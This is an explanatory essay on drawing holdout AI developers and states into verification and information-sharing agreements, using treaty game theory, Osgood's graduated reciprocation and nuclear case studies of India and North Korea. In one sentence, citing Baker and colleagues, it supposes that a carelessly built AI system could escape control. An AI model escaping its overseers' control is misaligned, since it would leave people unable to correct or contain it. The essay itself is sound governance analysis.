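# Bringing a non-participating AI developer or state into verification and information-sharing commitments

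## Why a state or developer stays out, and what can change its choice

Verification and information-sharing commitments are promises by a state or company to let others check its AI work or to tell them about it. A developer may promise to let an outside body test a new model before release, or to tell a government when one of its systems causes an accident. Two states may promise to show each other that neither is training models above an agreed size. These promises matter most for frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and for the states that host them. No world authority can make a state sign, and companies can often decline too, so a commitment may not cover the parties whose work matters most. Governments faced the same problem earlier with nuclear inspections and pollution treaties, and much of the theory about non-participants comes from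 those two fields.

### Terms

Verification means that someone else uses evidence to check whether a party is doing what it promised. The best-known example is nuclear safeguards, the inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party being checked the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. It separates cooperative verification, which needs the Prover's help, from unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and intelligence work. Outside testing is a further unilateral method for AI. Anyone with an account can probe a public model, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) without asking its developer. Outside testing can't show what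 a company does with its unreleased models.

An information-sharing commitment is a promise to report specified facts to another party or to the public, such as every serious incident within fifteen days. It can exist without anyone verifying the reports, and it is easier to start with. Harack and colleagues judge that states could today verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits, but that verifying rules on what data centres compute would take about five years of serious preparation.

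A non-participant is a state or developer that has not accepted a given commitment, whether by refusal, delay or exclusion. The term applies to each commitment separately, so a company that publishes its test results but turns away auditors participates in one arrangement and not in the other. A concession is something of value that a non-participant receives in return for a step towards participation, such as a licence to buy advanced chips for a state that lets inspectors count them. An incremental exchange is a sequence of small concessions and small commitments, each dependent on the one before. For example, the state might get a tenth of the chips after one inspection and the next tenth after another. Regional engagement brings a state in through an arrangement with its neighbours, where a global treaty or a single great power has failed to do so or would fail. Two neighbours might agree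 to inspect each other's laboratories long before either would admit American or Chinese inspectors.

### Reasons for staying out

The most obvious reason to stay out is cost, a problem that money can solve. Tests delay releases, audits take up engineers' time, and some of the schemes that Harack and colleagues examine would need new hardware in data centres.

Money does less to ease concerns about secrecy, and paying for inspections will not make a government that fears espionage feel safer. The evidence that reassures a Verifier may also expose a company's code or a military's use of AI. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

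One reason to stay out is distrust of what the other members will do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. It adds that such restraint would also achieve little against some dangers, because if one carelessly built system anywhere could help terrorists or escape control, the careful party would remain exposed despite its own precautions.

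A government may stay out because it doubts that others will comply, or because it believes the rules favour a rival. These reasons are easy to confuse, but proof that everyone complied would persuade only the first kind of government to sign. Baker and colleagues describe something close to the second reason in both the US and China. Technology lobbyists told the US Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, while the Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. These arguments were about domestic law, but they apply to a treaty with little change.

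A free-rider wants everyone else to keep the agreement so that it can benefit from a safer world without taking on any of the burden.

Some outsiders were never invited. Founders may have good reasons to limit participation. For example, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends climate talks among only the twenty or so largest emitters, which deliberately leaves out most countries. The obvious remedy is to invite the outsiders, but by then a state that did not help draft the rules may suspect that they serve someone else's interests.

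Outsiders do not announce which of these reasons keeps them out, and they have some incentive to misstate it. A free-rider, for example, benefits from claiming that it stays out to protect its secrets. Negotiators who believe this will spend their effort on confidential inspection methods, and the outsider still will not join.

### The participation condition and the compliance condition

A short model that appeared online in 2026 expresses the outsider's choice as two inequalities. Its author reports having no formal training in computer science or game theory. The model covers one developer with three options: join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Staying outside has a value of zero, and the other two options are valued as follows.

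U_follow = V − C − p_honest·F

U_cheat = V + G − H − p_cheat·F

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | Value of membership at the current level of coverage |
| C | Cost of following the rules |
| G | Extra gain from secretly breaking them |
| H | Cost of hiding the violation |
| F | Loss from a sanction: a fine, or a lost licence or market |
| p_cheat | Probability that a cheating member suffers the sanction |
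| p_honest | Probability that an honest member suffers it by mistake |

The participation condition is that joining and complying must beat staying out:

V − C − p_honest·F > 0

The compliance condition is that complying must beat secret cheating. Subtracting U_cheat from U_follow gives

(p_cheat − p_honest)·F > G + C − H

V cancels out, so a concession that every member receives, honest or not, can encourage a state or developer to join but not to be honest. A concession affects honesty only if members lose it when inspectors catch them cheating, in which case the loss counts towards F.

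A heavy penalty F deters cheating, but it also discourages honest developers who fear a false accusation from joining. A workable penalty has to lie between (G + C − H)/(p_cheat − p_honest) and (V − C)/p_honest.

The author's example uses V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, p_cheat = 0.50 and p_honest = 0.06, with the money amounts in a unit such as billions of euros. The floor is 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02, and the ceiling is 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real developer, so the example is useful mainly for showing how the bounds move.

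The range of workable penalties is most sensitive to coverage, the share of relevant frontier AI capacity that is both inside the arrangement and credibly verified. V is assumed to equal 0.80 times coverage, so coverage of 60% gives V = 0.48. If a large developer leaves and coverage drops to 30%, V falls to 0.24 and the penalty ceiling falls to 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67. The floor stays at 1.02, so no penalty satisfies both conditions. On these figures, that happens whenever coverage is below roughly 33%.

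Weak detection does less damage than missing members, because a stiffer penalty can make up for weak detection but not for missing members. If p_cheat falls by half, to 0.25, the floor rises to about 2.37, still well under the ceiling, so a stiffer penalty restores compliance. In the same example, the first developer to join faces zero coverage, so V is zero, but joining still costs 0.20. No developer will join first unless someone offers it a concession.

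The formulas include several of the reasons for staying out. Cost and secrecy both enter through C. Distrust of other members lowers coverage, because capacity that nobody can credibly verify does not count. Fear of a biased or clumsy inspector enters through p_honest. Free-riding fits less well, because the formulas fix the outsider's payoff at zero however many others join. That is reasonable if membership brings something like market access, but much less so if the main benefit is a safer world, which outsiders would also enjoy.

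### Why voluntary agreements stay small

Economists who study pollution treaties start from that benefit to outsiders. No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models agreements that enforce themselves, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the model, members choose the amount of clean-up that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the amount that is best for itself.

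A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies the model to ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country removes is worth 10 to every country. Removing q units costs a country 0.125q². Each outsider always removes 40 units, while each member removes more as membership grows.

| Members | Each member removes | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten together |
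|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have joined, an outsider earns 4,600 and would earn the same as the third member, so it loses nothing by joining. When three have joined, an outsider earns 6,200 and would earn only 5,600 as the fourth member, so the agreement stops growing. Starting with all ten countries as members does not solve the problem, because the first to leave would raise its earnings from 20,000 to 32,600. The stable agreement of three achieves about 12% of the gain that all ten could have had.

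The members can punish one that leaves only by cleaning up less. They still choose what is best for those who remain, so they reduce their cleanup only a little, and they would not carry out a threat to reduce it further.

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, likewise report that in the early models, typically two or three countries join without added incentives. Later work with quadratic costs and benefits put the maximum at four. However, the FAO chapter reports that other cost curves produce stable agreements with anything from no members to all of them, and that large memberships arise mostly where cooperation would have gained very little. Barrett later found, in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), that three countries are too many for some problems while 200 count as few for others. Even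 so, the temptation to leave cooperation to others tends to grow with the gains from cooperating.

Unlike climate change, frontier AI involves few important players. A climate agreement that only three of ten countries join is a poor result, but three frontier developers might hold a large share of the world's AI capacity. However, a developer that stays out benefits from the safety its slower, more careful rivals provide and may also take their customers, which makes free-riding even more attractive.

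### Four ways to change the choice

Payment is the most direct remedy. In the ten-country example, a fourth country loses 600 by joining, while the three existing members each gain 1,000. They could cover its loss by paying 200 each and still gain 800 apiece. But each payer would then earn 5,400 as a member and could earn 6,200 by leaving, so the payment works only if the payers have bound themselves to stay. In a related result, Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can make the stable group larger in their model.

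Members can make staying out less attractive by reserving for themselves a benefit that outsiders want and cannot easily get elsewhere. This is the most direct remedy for free-riding. The standard example is a ban on trade with countries outside a treaty, though an outsider with its own supplier can ignore such a ban.

Smaller regional agreements help when the problem is regional. For example, FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a regional agreement on plant pests under which a committee with one representative per country decides by majority what measures members should apply to imported plants. The worldwide International Plant Protection Convention, with 81 signatories, is weaker. But for climate change, a global problem, VoxEU reports that splitting the UN talks into smaller blocs would not help. It reports that a bargain among the largest emitters would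 help, and that even two or three competing treaties among them would cut emissions. A regional AI agreement is better suited to building trust between neighbours than to containing a model that people can use anywhere.

Cheaper or less intrusive verification makes both conditions easier to meet, because C appears in each. More accurate verification also helps, by raising p_cheat and lowering p_honest. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with expanding what was politically possible late in the Cold War, culminating in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Better verification can also make a concession possible. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how buyers use the chips, narrower controls might replace sweeping bans. A state that cannot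 buy the chips now would then have a reason to accept inspection.

### Osgood's graduated reciprocation

Payments and inspections still have to begin somewhere, and two parties who distrust each other will both prefer to go second. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way round this in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted six of the book's rules, and Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, set out a later list of ten. In order of use they come to this:

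1. One side chooses a small concession that it can afford even if it gets nothing back. The concession must leave its ability to retaliate intact.
2. It announces the step publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. It does not specify the form too exactly, since an invitation with precise terms sounds like a demand.
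3. It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and in a way that the other side can check.
4. If the other side responds in kind, the next step is larger. If not, further steps follow at about the same level of risk.

In Osgood's version of graduated reciprocation, the initiatives continue for a considerable time even without an answer. He compared them to steady pounding on a nail. His rules do not have the initiator take the concession back if nothing comes in return, although accounts of the method often end with that step. His method also differs from an incremental exchange, in which a missed step stops the next one. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) used thirty-round Prisoner's Dilemma games to test a version that included some retaliation against exploitation.

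Osgood had modest concessions in mind. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) mentions withdrawing from some foreign bases, and making the American early-warning system work in both directions to show that Washington did not intend to strike first. A frontier developer could do something comparable by publishing a summary of its own incidents and inviting a competitor to do the same.

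The usual real-world example dates from 10 June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop atmospheric nuclear tests unless another country resumed them. Five days later, by Osgood's account, Khrushchev welcomed the move and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban followed. It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, counts him as a user of the method and notes that his papers list a copy of the book sent by a member of the public. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The episode is better evidence that a rival may reciprocate a small unilateral step than that anyone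 can carry out the whole programme.

It stalled within months because West Germany and other allies objected and an American election was approaching, not because Moscow cheated. The Soviet side had also begun offering initiatives of its own. Ignoring them would weaken the new spirit, but by answering them Washington risked losing control of the process.

Critics said from the start that an opponent could accept the concessions and give nothing in return. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, argued that the strategy assumed the Soviets would be willing to reciprocate, and that it overlooked people at home, such as workers in arms factories, whose livelihoods depended on the contest. Osgood replied that doing nothing was also risky, and that with GRIT the risk came "in small packages" because no single step gave up enough to matter, the initiator kept its weapons, and steps grew only after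 the other side had responded. Bidgood observes that Osgood's 1980 list of rules put much more emphasis than the original on protecting the initiator against defection.

The reply is a good one for early steps but weaker for later ones. Bidgood, drawing on the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, argues that the stakes rise with each round, as does the temptation to exploit them, and that the method does not ensure that a partner who was honest about small things will be honest about large ones. Small packages also protect the giver only if it can stop or reverse what it has given. A government can resume weapons tests within a month, but it cannot take back a technique that it has explained to a rival's engineers. Harack and colleagues therefore expect misuse by the recipient to remain the main limit on agreements to transfer AI knowledge or resources. For AI, access that the giver can switch off is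 thus a safer first concession than know-how.

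## India accepts partial nuclear inspection in exchange for trade, 2005 to 2014

For decades India kept international inspectors out of most of its nuclear programme. Between 2005 and 2014 it opened part of it to them so that it could buy fuel and reactors abroad. It kept its weapons and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most other states had to join before they could buy the same things. Suppliers can withdraw their concession by stopping fuel sales, since a power reactor needs fresh fuel for as long as it runs.

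### The treaty India refused

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a bargain between two classes of state. Five members are recognised as nuclear-weapon states and may keep their weapons. They promise not to share weapons technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, as Carl Robichaud explains in Asterisk, the treaty calls for cooperation on civilian nuclear technology. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2009) reports that India helped to negotiate the treaty but refused to join, arguing that it was discriminatory. Because India objected to its status under the treaty, cheaper or more discreet inspection could not have resolved the complaint.

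In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The United States had built power reactors for India at Tarapur and supplied heavy water for CIRUS, an Indian research reactor. It responded to the test by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on conditions for nuclear sales, and a few years later it stopped its own nuclear exports to India. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) includes the Group's account of a stricter rule it adopted in 1992. Any buyer other than the five nuclear-weapon states would have to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its nuclear activities. The rule hurt India, which was short of uranium, but India still did not accept full-scope safeguards, and it tested weapons again in 1998.

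### Promises and a dividing line, 2005 to 2006

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the exchange on 18 July 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush undertook to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change the international rules, so that India could trade. Singh undertook to separate civilian from military facilities, place the civilian ones under safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol, a supplement that normally gives the IAEA more information and wider access. He also agreed to continue India's halt on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls, support a treaty against producing bomb material, and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it. (Enrichment and reprocessing can both yield bomb material.)

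Several of these promises required little change from India because it was already keeping them. Either side could still have withdrawn at this stage, and each described the deal to suit its own audience. The Arms Control Association quotes the American official Nicholas Burns denying that the United States was recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, and Singh assuring parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme.

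India published its separation plan, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), in March 2006. It offered to open 14 of the 22 power reactors then running or under construction to inspection, in phases ending in 2014, which would raise the inspected share of generating capacity from 19% to 65%. The 22 exclude breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. The figure of 14 overstates the change because inspectors already covered four of the reactors and two more were imports still under construction. The new offer therefore came to eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each. India also promised to shut down CIRUS in 2010.

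In return, the United States assured India that it would help build a strategic reserve of nuclear fuel and, if supplies failed, would join India in convening friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. India promised safeguards "in perpetuity" but reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped arriving.

India alone decided which facilities were civilian. It left out any inside a larger strategic site, even those that did no military work. American nonproliferation experts objected that the type of facility matters as well as the number, because some types pose greater proliferation threats (Congressional Research Service, 2006). India replied that few of its facilities were purely civilian because its weapons work had grown out of its power programme, and that its breeder reactors were still at the research stage. India's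 reply explains why separation was hard, but it doesn't make the breeders less useful for weapons.

### Conditions and approvals, 2006 to 2008

Congress turned Bush's promise into a queue of conditions. The Hyde Act, which he signed on 18 December 2006, let the President exempt India from parts of American nuclear export law once seven conditions held:

1. India had provided a credible separation plan.
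2. The IAEA's Board of Governors had approved a safeguards agreement.
3. India had made substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol.
4. India was actively supporting a treaty against producing bomb material.
5. India was supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.
6. India was adhering to international export-control rules.
7. The Suppliers Group had agreed by consensus to make an exception.

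The Act gave India permission to trade later, and that permission was easy to withdraw. Section 106 ends the exemption if the President determines that India has tested another nuclear device. Congress also reserved a separate vote on the final agreement.

The IAEA Board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. India signed it on 2 February 2009, and it took effect on 11 May. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) has an annex for listing the facilities to be inspected, which was blank at signature. India would file its declaration only when it judged that conditions were right, and the preamble describes access to the international fuel market as an essential basis for India's consent. India therefore committed to a binding inspection procedure before it named the reactors, which it did after it had begun to receive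 fuel.

Once India lists a facility, safeguards on it end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. In 2018 a member of parliament asked how India might leave international safeguards in the national interest. The government replied that the agreement has "adequate provisions for termination" (Department of Atomic Energy, *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards*, 2018). Those provisions do not let India withdraw a working reactor on its own. The agreement's preamble also mentions "corrective measures" without defining them, which leaves their scope uncertain. A future Indian government could invoke them during a fuel cut-off, and the IAEA could dispute its reading.

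On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) adopted a waiver that lets members sell nuclear items to India for use in inspected civilian facilities, although India has not accepted full-scope safeguards. India offered almost nothing new in return. The waiver cites existing commitments that India's foreign minister had restated the day before. Any member can call for consultations if circumstances change, and each government still decides its own exports. But because the Group acts by consensus, a member with contracts in India could block a formal repeal.

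The waiver also ended Washington's control over India's reward, nuclear trade. France signed a nuclear agreement with India on 30 September, ten days before the United States signed its own. A French company agreed in December to supply 300 tonnes of uranium, and Russia delivered fuel the following April. According to Kerr, American companies still could not start trading in December 2009, because the President had not made the certifications that Congress required and India had not joined a convention on liability for accidents. By then Russia had promised to keep supplying fuel even if its agreement with India ended, so a future cut-off was less of a threat.

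### The Additional Protocol, 2009 to 2014

India had one large commitment left to settle, the Additional Protocol, and now had little reason to concede much. In the month of the waiver, it sent the IAEA a list of the measures it would accept (Crail, *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol*). The IAEA Board approved the resulting text in March 2009. Varadarajan observed in *India and the Additional Protocol* (2009) that India could buy from other countries even if the US Congress disliked the text.

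The IAEA had written its model protocol after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s. The model therefore covers mining, research and imports, and can give inspectors access to undeclared sites. India agreed to report on its exports, grant visas to inspectors, and allow remote transmission of data from IAEA devices in facilities already under safeguards. It did not agree to inspection of undeclared sites or to environmental sampling.

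Critics and defenders of India's additional protocol agree that it required little. *India ratifies an additional protocol* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) quotes a 2009 American cable that described the draft as weaker than the Russian and Chinese protocols. Varadarajan agreed that it was lighter than those of all five nuclear-weapon states and congratulated the Indian negotiators. He argued that the model protocol exists to uncover secret weapons work, which made no sense for a country with acknowledged weapons, but that export reports would help ensure that India did not inadvertently spread nuclear technology.

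Even this modest protocol took effect only on 25 July 2014, almost six years after the waiver. World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014) reports that the process stalled in Singh's last years in office. In the incremental exchanges described earlier, suppliers would have withheld part of the trade until the protocol was in force. Because the Hyde Act required only "substantial progress", suppliers had no trade left to withhold.

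### What inspectors could and could not see

India offered eight reactors for inspection in October 2009, four in 2010 and the last two on 12 December 2014, according to the facility list that the IAEA (2020) added to the agreement. In *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol* (Eurasia Review), Manpreet Sethi defends India's record and says that it carried out the plan on schedule. That is true of the reactors, but the spent-fuel store at Tarapur, due by 2009, was not added to the list until December 2012.

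| Part of the programme, end of 2014 | IAEA access |
|---|---|
| 14 power reactors, six imported and eight Indian-built | Routine inspection |
| Six fuel-making units at Hyderabad, two stores at Tarapur | Routine inspection |
| Reprocessing plants | Only while they handle safeguarded material |
| Eight other heavy-water power reactors | None |
| Two fast breeder reactors | None |
| Enrichment plants and submarine-propulsion facilities | None |
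| Uranium mines | None, and no reports |
| Nuclear exports | Reports only |

At a listed reactor, inspectors can audit the records, measure and sample the nuclear material, test the instruments and check how the plant is operating. The more material the reactor holds or handles, the more routine inspection is allowed, from no visits a year for the smallest amounts to access at all times for the largest. If a reprocessing plant handles safeguarded and other material together and cannot separate them, the whole batch comes under inspection. The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets and may publish very little of what it learns.

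Under this arrangement, inspectors can confirm that imported fuel stays in civilian use, but not how much plutonium India makes elsewhere or what India does with it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, which is a reason to accept a partial system as a start. India's list of reactors under inspection grew to 20 by August 2020, but the additions were all new plants. In 2018, eight operating power reactors were still outside inspection, the same number as in the 2006 plan.

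### Imported fuel and Indian uranium

The most serious technical objection is that imported fuel could free India's own uranium for weapons. India had too little uranium to supply both its power stations and its weapons program. If foreign fuel supplied the inspected reactors, India could send more of its own uranium to the uninspected ones, without any supplier's fuel entering a weapons facility.

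The eight Indian-built reactors that moved under inspection had a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts, and the eight that stayed outside had 2,350. If both groups use the same amount of fuel per megawatt, imports could free enough Indian uranium to run about three quarters of the uninspected capacity. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the inspected reactors would otherwise have run at full power on Indian uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the eight uninspected reactors could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year, and that the larger breeder could add up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. Anil Kakodkar, who then led India's Atomic Energy Commission, confirmed in a 2006 interview that the country's strategic needs called for plutonium from power reactors.

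The Indian government replied that both sides had agreed not to constrain the weapons programme, and that safeguards were there to keep foreign supplies out of it. The government thereby conceded the objection but denied that it mattered. A better defence is that the deal put eight reactors permanently off limits for weapons and committed India to closing CIRUS, one of two research reactors that supplied the weapons programme with plutonium. But India was short of uranium, not reactors, so the extra fuel probably helped the weapons programme more than the loss of those reactors hurt it.

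The Panel's figures describe what India could produce and are not evidence that it used the reactors that way. Outsiders cannot check whether it did by inspection, because India does not report on its mines. A deal that trades chips for security assurances has the same gap if it covers only the imported chips, because the buyer can move its other chips to military work.

### Rewarding a holdout

Nearly every other state had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection to obtain this trade, but India now obtained it without doing either. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said that the waiver violated the NPT's rules and condemned American pressure on six governments that had openly opposed it. In terms of the participation condition, the suppliers had raised the value of staying outside the NPT, which weakens every other state's reason to remain in it.

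Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, presented the waiver as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials", a reward for decades of not spreading nuclear technology. American motives were broader, and World Politics Review's *India's Latest IAEA Deal Too Little, Too Late to Undo NPT Damage* lists access to a potentially lucrative market and a counterweight to China.

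Most would-be holdouts could not satisfy either of those motives, so India is a poor model for them. India also waited 34 years after its first test for the waiver, a long delay for any imitator to accept. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, before the deal, so the deal did not cause its withdrawal. The harm is easier to see in smaller decisions. The 2009 cable reported a view within the IAEA that India's limited protocol set a bad precedent for Brazil, an NPT member that had not accepted a protocol of its own.

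The cable also named Pakistan, which, like India, had stayed outside the NPT and built weapons, and which had the most obvious claim to equal treatment. In 2005 the Pakistani writer Umer Farooq, in *Joining the Club*, interpreted the joint statement as giving India virtual nuclear-weapons status. Pakistan applied to join the Suppliers Group in May 2016, days after India did.

Defenders of the deal say India deserved different treatment from Pakistan because A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, ran an illicit network that sold nuclear technology. The distinction is fair, but the suppliers' waiver names only India and sets no criteria that another country could meet. This kept the exception narrow but gave Pakistan no reason to accept more inspection in the hope of earning the same terms.

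### The dispute over membership

The waiver let India buy from the Group's members but gave India no vote on their rules. Under the waiver's text, the Group's chair consults India about changes, and India is expected to follow them. In 2011 the Group tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing technology. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that the change effectively cancelled the waiver for those items. India had called the waiver "clean", although the 2008 text already left such sales under the Group's special restrictions.

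India then sought membership in the Suppliers Group. In 2016 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports, but the Suppliers Group did not admit it. NDTV reported that China and several other members objected because India had not signed the NPT. China had joined the consensus for the waiver eight years earlier, but membership would have given India more than the waiver did. Any member can block a decision, so India could have kept Pakistan out.

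The objection also revived the 1968 dispute over the NPT. When the Group considers new members, one factor is whether a country belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and India still regarded the NPT as discriminatory. In May 2026, the Group reported that it had 48 participants and still used this factor for admission. It was also still reporting on sales to India under the 2008 exception.

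## North Korea under a bilateral exchange and then regional talks, 1994 to 2009

Unlike India, which never joined the NPT, North Korea joined in 1985 and then broke its promise of full inspection by refusing to let the inspectors finish their work. The United States first tried to bring it back into compliance through a bilateral exchange of energy for a halt in plutonium production. When that collapsed, six governments, including North Korea and all its neighbours, tried again through regional talks. Because both attempts concerned the same state and largely the same buildings, this case comes closest to a direct comparison between a bilateral incremental exchange and regional engagement.

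### How much plutonium had North Korea made?

North Korea's nuclear programme was centred on Yongbyon. A small reactor there had been running since 1986 and could produce about six kilograms of plutonium a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is enough for one bomb, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch, 2009). Yongbyon also had a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and North Korea was building two much larger reactors.

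IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that their measurements did not match North Korea's declaration and pointed to plutonium it had not reported. The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and suspended the notice in June. In May 1994 it unloaded the small reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer use the fuel to reconstruct the reactor's history.

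By June 1994, the IAEA had spent more than a year demanding full inspection with the Security Council's support, and it had less access than when it started. After former President Jimmy Carter visited North Korea that month, negotiators turned to a deal that postponed for years the question of how much plutonium the country had already produced.

### The Agreed Framework, step by step

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The text, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), sets out roughly this order:

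1. Within a month, North Korea freezes its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities, and the IAEA monitors the freeze.
2. Within three months, shipments of heavy fuel oil begin. They rise to 500,000 tonnes a year, to replace the energy that the frozen reactors would have supplied.
3. An American-led consortium builds light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. The used fuel from the small reactor stays in storage meanwhile, and North Korea does not reprocess it.
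4. When a significant part of the reactor project is complete, but before the key nuclear components arrive, North Korea comes into full compliance with its safeguards agreement. This includes whatever the IAEA needs in order to check the 1992 declaration.
5. North Korea finishes dismantling the frozen facilities when the new reactors are complete.

The freeze covered the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel-making plant and the two unfinished reactors. The fuel unloaded in 1994 was the most urgent item because North Korea could have extracted plutonium from it within months. American technicians sealed it in canisters.

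The two governments also promised to reduce trade barriers and move towards full diplomatic relations. In his *Letter of Assurances* (1994), President Clinton pledged the "full powers of my office" to arrange financing for the reactors, but he could not guarantee that Congress would vote in support. From 1998, Congress required the President to certify progress in nuclear and missile negotiations before releasing money for the project (Manyin and Nikitin, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, 2014).

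### What each side delivered

Japan, South Korea and the United States founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to supply the oil and build the reactors. The European Union joined its board in 1997. The United States paid for much of the oil, while South Korea and Japan lent most of the money for the reactors.

The oil came late but nearly in full. The schedule called for 150,000 tonnes in the first year and 500,000 in each year after that, a total of 3.15 million by October 2001. According to KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002), about 3.10 million had arrived by the end of December, and the rest arrived in February. High oil prices caused much of the delay, and KEDO ended 2001 with $34 million in unpaid oil bills.

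KEDO also checked that North Korea burned the oil only for heat and electricity. It put flow meters in seven power stations and took readings from the control room of an eighth. Coal dust and unstable current kept breaking the equipment, and in 2001 the meters measured a smaller share of the oil than KEDO considered acceptable. When a meter failed, KEDO provisionally accepted North Korea's own figures if they were consistent with the plant's record.

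The reactors were much further behind. KEDO's main construction contract took effect only in February 2000, more than five years after the signing. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002, and KEDO expected to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005, two years after the reactors were due to be finished. North Korea caused some of the later difficulty. In April 2000, during a dispute over contract terms, it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site, and the contractor brought in some 430 workers from Uzbekistan.

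North Korea kept the freeze for eight years, with IAEA inspectors continuously at Yongbyon. At six kilograms a year, the small reactor alone could have made about 48 kilograms of plutonium in that time, and the larger reactors would have made far more had North Korea completed them. Nikitin (2009), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, puts the country's entire stock of separated plutonium in 2009 at 30 to 50 kilograms. The United States spent about $400 million through KEDO, according to Manyin and Nikitin. Even if the small reactor would have run only half the time, the freeze prevented the production of enough plutonium for several bombs at a low cost.

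### The collapse, October 2002 to January 2003

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons, a second route to a bomb that needs none of the frozen plants. The crisis then moved quickly:

- On 14 November KEDO's board suspended the oil from the December shipment onwards. It said that future shipments would depend on North Korea taking credible action to dismantle the enrichment programme completely.
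- On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze because the oil had stopped.
- On 22 December it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras. Five days later it ordered the inspectors out, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* has them leaving on 31 December.
- On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, with effect from the next day.

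The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. To meet this requirement, North Korea relied on the notice it had given in 1993 and then suspended just before the three months ran out. NPT members have never issued an agreed statement on whether the withdrawal was valid.

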